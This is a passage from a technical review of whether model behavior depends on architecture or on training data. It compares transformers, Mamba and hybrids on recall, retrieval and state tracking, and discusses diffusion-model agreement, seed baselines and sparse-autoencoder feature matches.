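| Transformer, training designed to make its representations less useful | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the least useful representations, even though its loss is the lowest possible. It contains the correct probability of every word but doesn't organize the sentence in a way that helps with a new task. Larger models outscored smaller ones by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points at almost the same loss, depending on the artificial language.

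These results don't contradict the curves found by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who tested models without training them further. Liu and colleagues didn't compare architectures, but they cite a study led by Yi Tay in which a deep, narrow transformer outperformed a shallow, wide one with the same loss. Whether models with equal loss perform equally well may therefore depend on whether a developer trains them further.

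Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 are a modern example, although their losses weren't exactly equal. Merrill and colleagues gave both models nearly the same further training, with some extra examples of tool use for the hybrid. After the first stage, which used long written solutions, the hybrid scored higher on MMLU (80.5 to 74.9) but lower on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition (66.2 to 69.6).

In the final stage, the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards the hybrid's lead on MMLU had shrunk slightly to 4.5 points, and its deficit on AIME had grown to 13.4. It also trailed by 12.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks on which it had been ahead before the further training. It led by 13.0 on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to open-ended requests. The developers had designed the training examples for the transformer, and they expect adapting them to the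 hybrid would help. The hybrid's scores also fell sharply under some settings of the software that runs it, probably because rounding errors build up in its recurrent state. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers ran the hybrid rather than from what it had learned.

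## Tests of single skills: recall, copying and state tracking

Most of the benchmarks behind loss-to-loss curves consist of short questions about general knowledge and common sense. A model can do well on them and still lack a particular skill, just as it can have a low average loss and lack a rare skill, so researchers also test skills one at a time. Recall of earlier text is an obvious choice because transformers and linear models do it in very different ways.

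Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" once, and much later the name "Ada" comes up again. A transformer can predict "Quill" in two steps. One attention layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "Quill" has a record that it followed "Ada". A later layer compares the new "Ada" with these records, finds the match and copies "Quill". The transformer can still attend to every earlier token, so this works even when a lot of text lies in between.

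A linear model can predict "Quill" only if its fixed-size state stored the pair at the first mention and later text hasn't overwritten it. But at the first mention, nothing in the story indicated that the surname would matter.

### Recall in ordinary text

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this skill contributes to loss. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile. Some used attention, and others used gated convolutions, an older alternative that combines earlier tokens mostly by their distance rather than their content. The researchers looked for pairs of neighboring tokens that had already appeared in the same passage but were rare in the training data, and counted the second token of each repeated pair as requiring recall.

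Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap in loss between the gated convolutions and attention. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a loss of 2.25 and RWKV, an early linear model that Arora and colleagues analyze as a gated convolution, had 2.28. On recall tokens, the transformer's loss was 0.69 and RWKV's was 1.34, which means the transformer typically gave the right token a probability of 50% and RWKV gave it 26%. On all other tokens, RWKV was slightly better, with a loss of 2.35 compared with the transformer's 2.36.

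This closely resembles the invented example near the start, in which a small advantage on many tokens hid a large weakness on a few. Making the gated convolution bigger didn't help much either. One with 1.4 billion parameters still predicted recall tokens worse than a transformer with 70 million.

The 82% figure may not apply to newer linear models such as Mamba, in which the content of each token determines what is stored. The method of finding recall tokens is also rough, since it misses cases where a text refers back to something in different words.

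### Copying strings and looking up phone numbers

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained models only to copy random strings of letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task, although both had around 160 million parameters. When the researchers trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' fell much more gradually.

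A fixed-size state can't hold an arbitrarily long string, but Mamba's state probably had enough room for a string of 300 letters. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of only 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which take up far more space than 300 letters. The size limit therefore probably doesn't explain why Mamba took so much longer to learn how to use its state.

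The transformer's method also has a weakness. It finds its place by matching the last few letters it wrote against the original string, so it may continue from the wrong place if a long run of letters occurs twice, and its copying did fail on such strings.

Jelassi and colleagues also gave existing models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, with both trained on the Pile. The Mamba models had lower loss on the Pile, but Pythia models of similar size were much better at finding the number. This result counts against the stronger forms of the equal-loss version of the claim.

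Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, repeated the phone-book test at a more realistic scale. They trained models with about 8 billion parameters on the same data with the same settings. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 54.7 on 12 standard tasks and the transformer averaged 53.2. But the transformer answered phone-book questions almost perfectly up to its full training length of 4,096 tokens, while Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at around 500 tokens.

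The linear models' wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, which suggests that the models had stored an approximate copy of the phone book. Waleffe and colleagues also tried naming the person before showing the phone book, so that a model could pick out the entry to store. This helped, but accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens, so not having the name in advance explains only part of the problem.

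Recall can also affect a benchmark that seems to test something else. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29% on MMLU, compared with 46% for the transformer, with five worked examples in the prompt. The prompt lists four answers labeled A to D, and the model must give the letter of the right one. Waleffe and colleagues then removed the list and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. Mamba-2 scored 38% and the transformer 39%. Mamba-2 had learned about as much as the transformer but was bad at connecting an answer to its letter.

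### Retrieval at nearly equal perplexity

Allen-Zhu ran the largest set of controlled comparisons, with results public since December 2025. The set includes 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Most were trained on a trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, and a few on two trillion. Sixteen were Llama-style transformers, and the other 48 were linear models (Mamba-2, gated linear attention or Gated DeltaNet). Half of the models in each group also had *Canon layers*, which add to each token a weighted sum of itself and the three tokens before it.

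In the retrieval test, a model reads five sentences of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", separated by unrelated Wikipedia text, and must give the first person's birth year. Random guessing among the five years is right 20% of the time. Without the Wikipedia text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model scored above 73.3%.

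The next table compares four of the 8-billion-parameter models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here measured per word on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Average of 13 benchmarks | WikiText perplexity | Retrieval with 2,000 inserted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 9.60 | above 97% |
| Transformer with Canon | 67.7 | 9.19 | above 97% |
| Gated linear attention with Canon | 68.0 | 9.22 | 66.6% |
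| Gated DeltaNet with Canon | 68.2 | 9.20 | 68.2% |

The perplexities of 9.19 and 9.20 correspond to a difference in loss of about 0.001 nats per word. The transformer with Canon and the Gated DeltaNet with Canon are therefore as close to equal loss as any pair of models in this debate, yet their scores on a simple retrieval task differ by about 30 points. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so sampling error is a point or two. The plain transformer has the highest perplexity of the four models and still retrieves far better than either linear model.

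This is strong evidence against any form of the equal-loss version that requires equal results on individual skills, but it has two weaknesses. It would be more natural to match losses on held-out text from the training corpus than on WikiText, which isn't from that corpus. Allen-Zhu also reports each score from whichever learning rate gave the best result, so the perplexity and the retrieval score in one row may come from different runs. The retrieval gap doesn't depend on this choice, because at one shared learning rate the Gated DeltaNet with Canon retrieved 68.2% of the birth years and the transformer with Canon 98.2%, although the Gated DeltaNet had the higher benchmark average.

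Each layer of the 8-billion-parameter linear models has a state of about a million numbers. Five names and years would take up a tiny part of it, so a lack of memory can't be why these models do worse here. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that a linear model has to learn to protect these facts while unrelated text passes through its state, whereas a transformer keeps every token automatically. The theorem about fixed-size states correctly predicts which architecture will do worse, but the actual cause seems to be how easily each one learns the skill.

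An apparently similar test, called "needle in a haystack", gives very different results. Researchers hide one artificial sentence in a long text, such as a statement that a certain word's "special magic number" is 7392041, and ask for the number. With about 500 tokens of text, every model that Allen-Zhu trained scored above 99%. A linear model can easily learn to store such a sentence because it stands out, whereas a birth year looks like everything else in an encyclopedia. Claims that linear models handle long texts often depend on needle tests, so those claims are weaker than they look.

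Retrieval also varies among transformers. With 4,000 inserted tokens, the plain transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.8% and the one with Canon scored 93.1%, though their losses on WikiText differed by only about 0.04 nats per word. The Canon version also used a different positional encoding, so Canon layers may not explain the whole difference. With this many inserted tokens, the prompt can slightly exceed the transformers' training length of 4,096 tokens, and positional encodings matter most beyond that length. With 5,000 inserted tokens, the plain transformers scored below 3%, worse than the best linear models. The transformers' advantage at retrieval therefore holds only for lengths close to those in training.

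### A question that every architecture fails

Allen-Zhu's other test gives the opposite result. The prompt lists the birth years of three people and matches each of three others to someone in the first group with the same birth year. The model must give the birth year of someone in the second group, so it has to work out whose year to look up and then look it up, without writing down the intermediate step.

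Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Even with no inserted text, when the whole problem is seven sentences long, every linear model and all the smaller transformers scored within five points of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage once the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu also tried several kinds of hybrid, and none could do the task reliably.

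As a remedy, Allen-Zhu recommends changing the training data by mixing in examples of retrieval and multi-step reasoning from an early stage, because in earlier experiments, such skills were hard to add after the main training run. This seems to support Betker's view. If all the designs fail in the same way, web text may be giving models too little practice at these skills.

When nearly every model fails a test, that is poor evidence that their architectures behave alike, because the test can't distinguish between architectures. None of the 64 runs included the recommended examples, so the runs don't show whether adding them would help.

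Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments with models of under 100 million parameters come closer to testing the claim. The models all trained on the same artificial text, which contained many multi-step lookups. A transformer with Canon layers soon solved these almost perfectly. Mamba-2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, also with Canon layers, struggled to reach 99% accuracy on even one or two steps. Better data made the skill learnable, but the architectures still differed in how quickly they learned it.

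Data has a clearer advantage on benchmark averages. Allen-Zhu cites three Nvidia training runs with the same model size and token budget but different web corpora, which averaged 53.2, 57.0 and 60.1 on ten benchmarks. Allen-Zhu's own eight designs with 8 billion parameters, all trained on one corpus, ranged only from 66.9 to 68.2 on a similar set. Architecture would seem to hardly matter if such averages were the only evidence. Allen-Zhu didn't vary the corpus, so the experiments can't show how much a change of data would improve retrieval.

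### State tracking and its combination with recall

Transformers have the disadvantage when a task requires many updates in sequence. Merrill and colleagues tested this with short computer programs, to see whether training produces the differences that their expressivity theorems predict. They trained a small transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid, each with four layers of the same width, on three tasks:

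- In the state-tracking task, a program gives five variables the values 0 to 4, reassigns them many times and asks for the value of one of them.
- In the recall task, it lists up to 128 bits and asks for the bit at one position.
- The combined task is the state-based recall described earlier, with swapped pointers into a list of bits.

The next table gives each model's accuracy at the hardest setting. The last column is for a hybrid whose recurrent layers lack the negative eigenvalues that would let them swap two values.

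| Task | Guessing | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 128 updates | 20% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Recall, 128 bits | 50% | 96% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Combined, 128 swaps and 128 bits | 50% | 54% | 64% | 100% | 57% |

The theorems predict this ranking, but they rule out success only on programs of unlimited length, and the transformer failed on short ones. It scored 51% after 4 updates and 28% after 8, although four layers should be enough to track so few. The training programs had 8 to 64 updates, so only the length of 4 was unusual. The Gated DeltaNet also failed at recall, although its state could easily hold 128 bits. As in the retrieval experiments, part of the gap seems to come from what training finds rather than what the architecture can express.

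These experiments count against the equal-compute version for this kind of data, since models of similar size were trained on the same kind of examples for the same number of steps. They don't test the equal-loss version, because the models' losses on the answers clearly differed. Training was sensitive to the learning rate and, in the combined task, to the random seed. Merrill and colleagues report the best run for each design, so the table doesn't show how reliably the designs learned.

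### Long documents

The small hybrid combined both skills perfectly, but it trained on nothing else. RULER, a collection of artificial tasks on long texts, tests something similar in full-sized language models. Its tasks include finding hidden facts, following chains of variable assignments and picking out the most common words. Merrill and colleagues ran it on Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 after further training on long documents.

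| Model | Method for extending the context | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (transformer) | YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

When both models use YaRN, which adjusts a model's positional encoding for longer texts, the hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 6.0 points at 64,000 tokens. Merrill and colleagues emphasize a larger lead of 14.1 points, which compares Olmo 3 using YaRN with the hybrid using DroPE, a method that removes the encoding altogether. They didn't apply DroPE to Olmo 3. They expected it to suit hybrids because recurrent layers read tokens in order and so already carry information about position. If they are right, part of DroPE's benefit still comes indirectly from the architecture.

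Olmo Hybrid does better than Olmo 3 on long texts, although it has fewer attention layers. The layers it replaces with Gated DeltaNet are the three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers that can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. In both models, about a quarter of the layers can attend to the whole text. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a hybrid would do against a transformer with full attention in every layer.

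Pure recurrent models do far worse. Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about as many tokens as Olmo Hybrid, scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens, 23.8 at 16,000 and zero at 64,000. Its developers used different data, which may explain some of the gap.

### How much these gaps matter and whether they last

Every question in a single-skill test requires the skill, so the score doesn't measure how often people need it. Recall is common in ordinary text, as suggested by the 6.4% of tokens in the Pile that involve it. It probably matters even more to people who give a model a document and ask about it. With 2,000 tokens of text, or about three pages, Allen-Zhu's best 8-billion-parameter linear model got almost a third of the birth years wrong. People who ask only general-knowledge questions might never notice this weakness.

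Hard state tracking may be much rarer. Removing negative eigenvalues ruined the small hybrid's accuracy on long programs, but it made almost no difference to language models trained on ordinary text. At about 1 billion parameters, hybrids averaged 0.669 bits per byte on benchmark answers with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them. These scores can't show whether the benchmarks seldom require this kind of tracking or ordinary training doesn't teach it even to models that could express it.

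More data closes some gaps but not others. In the experiments by Waleffe and colleagues, Mamba-2's deficit on MMLU shrank from 17 points to 1.4 as training data grew from 1.1 to 3.5 trillion tokens, but the model still began to fail the phone book test at around 500 tokens. Larger linear models are better at retrieval over short distances. With 500 inserted tokens, the lowest score among Allen-Zhu's linear models rose from 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters to 94.9% at 8 billion. Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that ten trillion training tokens, or a better mix of data, would make them reliable up to 4,000 tokens. If so, the gap would be in how much training the models need, and the limit version of the claim could still hold for texts of that length.

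Adding attention layers is a more dependable remedy. Waleffe and colleagues built a hybrid with 4 attention layers out of 56, and it beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks. After further training on long texts, it answered phone-book questions perfectly even when the list was longer than 150,000 tokens. But a phone book's very regular format may make a number easier to find than a birth year in ordinary prose. The hybrid had trouble with three tests that required combining information from several documents. Allen-Zhu proposes measuring birth-year retrieval in hybrids with different proportions of attention, but so far reports only that they fail the two-step question.

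## Direct comparisons of outputs and internal representations

Giving two models the same input and comparing what they produce is a stricter test than comparing their scores. It tests the strong forms of the equal-loss version of the claim imperfectly, because most studies that do this train both models on the same data but don't match their losses.

### The same image from the same noise

Image generators, Betker's own example, suit this method well. At each step of a diffusion model, a network called the denoiser estimates the clean image behind a noisy one, and a procedure called the sampler removes some of the noise. Some samplers also add fresh noise. Deterministic samplers add none, so the starting noise determines a model's final image. Researchers can therefore give two models the same starting noise and compare the images.

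*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Six used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again, and one used a transformer. The models also differed in their training methods and samplers. Each model generated pictures from the same 10,000 noise samples, and a copy-detection network rated how similar the pictures from different models were. A score of 0.4 indicates a strong visual resemblance. Even for the two least similar models, about 70% of the pairs scored above 0.6.

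This supports what Betker wrote about convolutional networks and vision transformers. But training on the same data isn't enough to produce such agreement. Zhang and colleagues also tested GANs (generative adversarial networks) and VAEs (variational autoencoders), two older kinds of generator that turn random numbers into pictures, and found no comparable agreement between models trained on the same images.

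The training objective explains the difference. For a given source of images and amount of noise, only one denoiser has the lowest possible average squared error. It outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Two models that come close to this denoiser will turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. The objectives of GANs and VAEs don't fix which random numbers should produce which picture. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) points out that one can rotate the space of random numbers in such a model arbitrarily, so the mapping varies from one training run to the next.

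The agreement therefore comes from the data and the objective together, which contradicts "nothing else". The experiments also don't test Betker's claim that autoregressive sampling gives the same images as diffusion, because all seven models were diffusion models or close relatives.

The agreement between architectures largely disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used models trained on CIFAR-10 to fill in missing parts of images, a task called inpainting. U-Nets still agreed with each other, as did transformers, but U-Nets agreed much less with transformers. The researchers suggest two possible causes without testing them. One is that inpainting gives the denoiser out-of-distribution inputs. The other is that the inpainting method uses the denoiser's slope, meaning how its output changes with its input. Two functions can have almost equal values but very different slopes. For example, adding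 $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

### Networks trained on different images

The limit version of the claim predicts that models converge as their data grows, even if they see different examples from the same source. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this for a single architecture in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. With 100 or fewer images each, the networks memorized their training sets and produced different faces from the same noise. With 1,000 images, they produced distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble the images in either training set.

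The particular photographs no longer mattered. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the networks have powerful inductive biases, so their agreement does not show that the source of the data determines the result. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution of images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 100,000 photographs are far too few to determine the distribution without further assumptions. The two networks can agree after so few examples because their shared design and training method favor the same solutions.

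They then looked for these biases directly. A trained denoiser locally breaks an image into a set of patterns, keeps those that probably belong to the picture and shrinks those that are probably noise. In networks trained on photographs, the patterns were waves that followed the outlines of objects and filled the smooth areas between them. The researchers next trained networks on artificial images for which such waves aren't the best choice. The networks came close to the ideal denoiser but kept some wave-like content that it would have removed. Nothing in the training data favored this content, so the tendency to keep it must have come from the architecture or the training method.

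Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan varied both the images and the architecture. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, each on two separate sets of 30,000 faces, and all four models produced similar pictures from the same noise. Much of this similarity has a simple source. The researchers compared the networks with the best *linear* denoiser, which uses only the average training image and the covariance matrix of the pixels. Along a direction in which the images have variance $\lambda$, and with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, this denoiser keeps a fraction

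$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}$$

of the input's deviation from the average. With $\sigma^2=1$, it keeps 90% along a direction with variance 9, and 9% along a direction with variance 0.1. The formula contains nothing about a neural network, yet the pictures it generates resemble those from the U-Net and the transformer. When the researchers deliberately divided the training images so that the two sets had different averages or variances, networks trained on them agreed much less.

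This is good evidence that data controls the broad appearance of a generated image, but weaker evidence that it controls the detail. In Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's theory of linear denoisers, low-variance directions, which hold much of an image's fine detail, take more training images to learn correctly. The deep networks also agreed with each other less than the linear denoisers did, because deep networks pick up more complicated patterns. Two pictures can therefore be close in average pixel value and still differ in the details a viewer cares about.

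### Where new images come from

A diffusion model can generate a new image only if it fails to minimize its training loss. For a finite training set $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss has an exact formula. Leaving out a scaling factor that some versions apply to the images, it is

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(x)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

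The exact solution to the denoising objective outputs a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy input $x$. As the noise level $\sigma$ falls, the nearest image gets almost all the weight, so the final image is a copy of a training image. This solution depends only on the data and the objective. Models trained on large datasets produce new images instead, so something else must keep them from reaching it, and researchers disagree about what.

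*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) attributes the models' creativity to two properties of convolution. *Locality* means each output pixel depends only on a patch of input pixels around it. *Equivariance* means shifting the input shifts the output equally, because the network applies the same operation at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser with both properties. It matches each patch of the noisy image separately to patches from anywhere in the training set, so the final image is a mosaic of pieces from many training images.

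Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The unconstrained denoiser can produce only those two. A local denoiser with 3-by-3-pixel patches can produce any pattern in which each pixel matches the majority color of the patch around it, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size.

The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, and compared the results on four datasets. The median $r^2$, which measures how much of the variation in pixel values a prediction explains, was between 0.89 and 0.96. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of denoising, each pixel depends on a patch only a few pixels wide, so a leg can form in one part of the picture regardless of how many have formed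 elsewhere. The predictions used some information from the trained networks, because the researchers chose the patch size at each noise level to fit those networks.

This study also contains a counterexample to Betker's claim about identical images. On a dataset of faces, a U-Net generated more orderly faces than a ResNet did from the same noise. At each step, a pixel in the ResNet's output could depend on at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, while in the U-Net it could depend on the whole image. The U-Net could therefore use each pixel's position in the image to place eyes where they usually go. The size of the area a pixel can depend on is determined by how the layers connect as well as by the number of weights, so a defender of Betker could only partly explain the difference by replying that this ResNet wasn't "sufficiently large".

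The theory is less accurate for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other directly. For a U-Net with attention layers trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training images. Where the theory predicted a mosaic, the network often produced a recognizable object on a smoother background.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the training images rather than the architecture. They measured how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel in a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, both trained on CIFAR-10. Attention lets the transformer use the whole image, yet both networks relied mostly on nearby pixels, in similar patterns. These patterns also matched those of the best linear denoiser,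 which depends only on the correlations between pixels. In a network trained on centered faces, the patterns were not local, and a pixel near one eye depended on pixels around the other.

Their most persuasive experiment changed the data but kept the architecture the same. They added a faint letter W to every training image, in a color chosen at random for each image, so that the values of the pixels within the W were correlated. A U-Net trained on these images learned to use the whole W when estimating a pixel inside it, even though convolution favors compact patches. This is direct evidence that data can determine which parts of an image a network relies on.

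Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the fitted patches in Kamb and Ganguli's approach with patterns calculated from pixel correlations. The table gives the average $r^2$ between several predictions and the output of a trained U-Net without attention. A negative value means the prediction was worse than guessing a constant.

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
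|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser with the lowest training loss | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's local denoiser | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Best linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Denoiser using pixel correlations | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The denoiser that uses pixel correlations beats the local one on all three datasets. But it explains only about half of the variation on handwritten digits, while a second U-Net explains nearly all of it. The two U-Nets must share something that pixel correlations don't capture, which could be more complex regularities in the data, a common inductive bias, or both. Comparing copies of one architecture can't separate these possibilities.

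Kamb and Ganguli's denoiser also scores far lower here than in their own tests, where it reached about 0.9 on digits. The two groups tested different networks under different settings, so the ranking may partly depend on those choices.

Neither side's evidence rules out the other's explanation. The data determines which pixels carry useful information about each other. But the denoiser that copies training images also comes from the data, and it isn't local. Pixel correlations alone can't explain why a U-Net and a transformer both learn something closer to the linear denoiser than to the copying one. Both networks must have an inductive bias toward the linear denoiser, whether from their architecture, limited size or training method. In a revised summary of their work, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture influences image quality, but say its main role is to capture locality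 already present in the data.

Changing the architecture can still change how well a model generalizes. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization in Diffusion Transformers* reports that generalization in diffusion transformers is closely associated with local attention in the early layers, and that restricting attention to smaller windows improved generalization. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the architectural explanation, based on locality and equivariance, to models that generate discrete tokens instead of continuous pixel values.

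### Word probabilities in language models

For language models, researchers can compare the probabilities that different models give to the same word in the same context. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, did this with more than 1,400 checkpoints of transformers, Mamba and RWKV. They tried to predict each log-probability from three simple quantities:

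- how common the word is,
- how often it follows the four words before it,
- how close its meaning is to that of the preceding text.

These three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation at best, depending on the model, but that was early in training, when models have learned little more than how common each word is. The share explained fell as training continued, though it stayed above half even for the largest transformer, which has 12 billion parameters. The quantities explain the least about large, well-trained models, which are the ones people want to use.

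Models of all three architectures went through the same stages, first matching the frequencies of single words, then those of pairs, and then those of longer sequences. The stages were also the same for two training corpora, OpenWebText and the Pile. The fit hardly changed even when the researchers took the word counts from the corpus that a model *hadn't* trained on. If the similar stages showed that architecture is unimportant, they would show the same about data, so they are too general to separate the effects of the two. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the task of predicting the next word may be the largest factor, and "perhaps the decisive one".

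A smaller part of the study is more relevant to the equal-loss version of the claim. The researchers trained 18 models with 130 to 169 million parameters, six for each architecture, and showed them the same text in the same order for each seed. From the 80th training step onward, any two models' log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the models had the same architecture.

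Models with a correlation this high can still differ in their predictions. Suppose model A gives three possible words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Model B squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 91%, 7% and 2%. The log-probabilities of A and B have a correlation of exactly 1, because one set is a linear function of the other. Yet B favors the first word much more strongly and gives the third word less than a fifth of the probability that A does. The 18 models also trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the architectures stay this close over a full training run.

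### The difference between two random seeds

The baseline for such comparisons is the difference between two training runs of the same architecture. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured this difference in Pythia transformers with 14 to 410 million parameters, using five training runs for each size. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which detects the difference in confidence that correlation misses. For models A and B in the example above, the divergence is about 0.19 nats.

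For the first 16 training steps, the models barely changed, and all of them gave every token about the same probability. They then became more similar until about step 256, as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart as they began to use context, and after that they slowly converged. Larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had been before training.

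The loss kept falling throughout. Two models can therefore both get closer to the true distribution while getting further from each other, which is consistent with the earlier bound. Models trained with different seeds differed most on rare tokens and on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and least on common function words, such as "the". On rare tokens, the models were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Because common words dominate ordinary text, averaging over it makes the models look more alike than they are on names and technical terms.

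To apply this baseline, let $\overline D(A,B)$ be the average divergence between models of architectures $A$ and $B$, taken in both directions, and let $A'$ and $B'$ be copies trained with other seeds. The part that architecture adds is then

$$\Delta=\overline D(A,B)-\tfrac12\left[\overline D(A,A')+\overline D(B,B')\right].$$

If two seeds typically differ by 0.10 nats and two architectures by 0.11, architecture accounts for only 0.01 nats of the difference. Fehlauer and colleagues didn't compare architectures, so their study gives the baseline for transformers but not $\Delta$. Michaelov and colleagues report a minimum correlation of 0.93 across pairs of seeds and pairs of architectures together, so that figure can't show how much architecture adds either.

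The baseline also shows that "nothing else" is false if taken literally. The seed, which sets a network's starting weights and often the order of its training examples, affects what the model predicts. This does not rule out the milder claim that architecture matters no more than the seed.

### Features inside transformers and Mamba

One study, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), did make this comparison with seeds, but for internal representations instead of outputs. It compared a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, both trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break up a model's internal activity into thousands of *features*. Each feature is active on only a few tokens, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as a punctuation mark or a topic.

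They ran both models on a million tokens of text and, for each Pythia feature, searched for the Mamba feature whose activity matched it best. They then repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original model. The table shows the average correlation of the best matches.

| Features of the original Pythia model compared with | Average best correlation |
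|---|---|
| Features of the same model, from new autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Features of a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the seed lowered the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by another 0.02. For more than 60% of the features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in the other Pythia model. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, with a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 typically having its match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. These results are some of the best evidence that architecture adds little to the difference between two training runs.

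However, the comparison slightly favors Mamba. Because Mamba has twice as many layers, the search covered about 590,000 Mamba features but only about 295,000 in the other Pythia model, and a larger pool makes a good match by chance more likely. The closest matches were also mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or digit. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang, Ge and colleagues add that autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss may differ more between architectures.

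The researchers also examined how Mamba continues a repeated sequence, as when a model predicts "Quill" after the second "Ada" in the earlier example. They replaced parts of Mamba's internal activity with activity from an altered text and checked which replacements changed the prediction. Mamba uses much the same two steps as a transformer. For reasons the researchers don't know, though, it tends to store the pair of names one token late, at the word after "Quill".

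### Why similar features don't guarantee equal behavior

In the phone-number test by Jelassi and colleagues, Mamba models did much worse than Pythia models of similar size. So models from the two families can have similar features and use much the same method to continue a repeated sequence, yet perform very differently on a task that depends on that kind of method.

A high correlation between two features can hide rare differences, because correlations are averages over ordinary text. Suppose that a feature in a transformer is active on 1% of tokens and signals that the current name appeared earlier. Mamba has an identical feature, except that it is inactive when the earlier mention is more than 500 tokens back. If the earlier mention is that far back in 2% of the cases, the correlation between the two features is 0.99, even though the Mamba feature fails in all of those cases.

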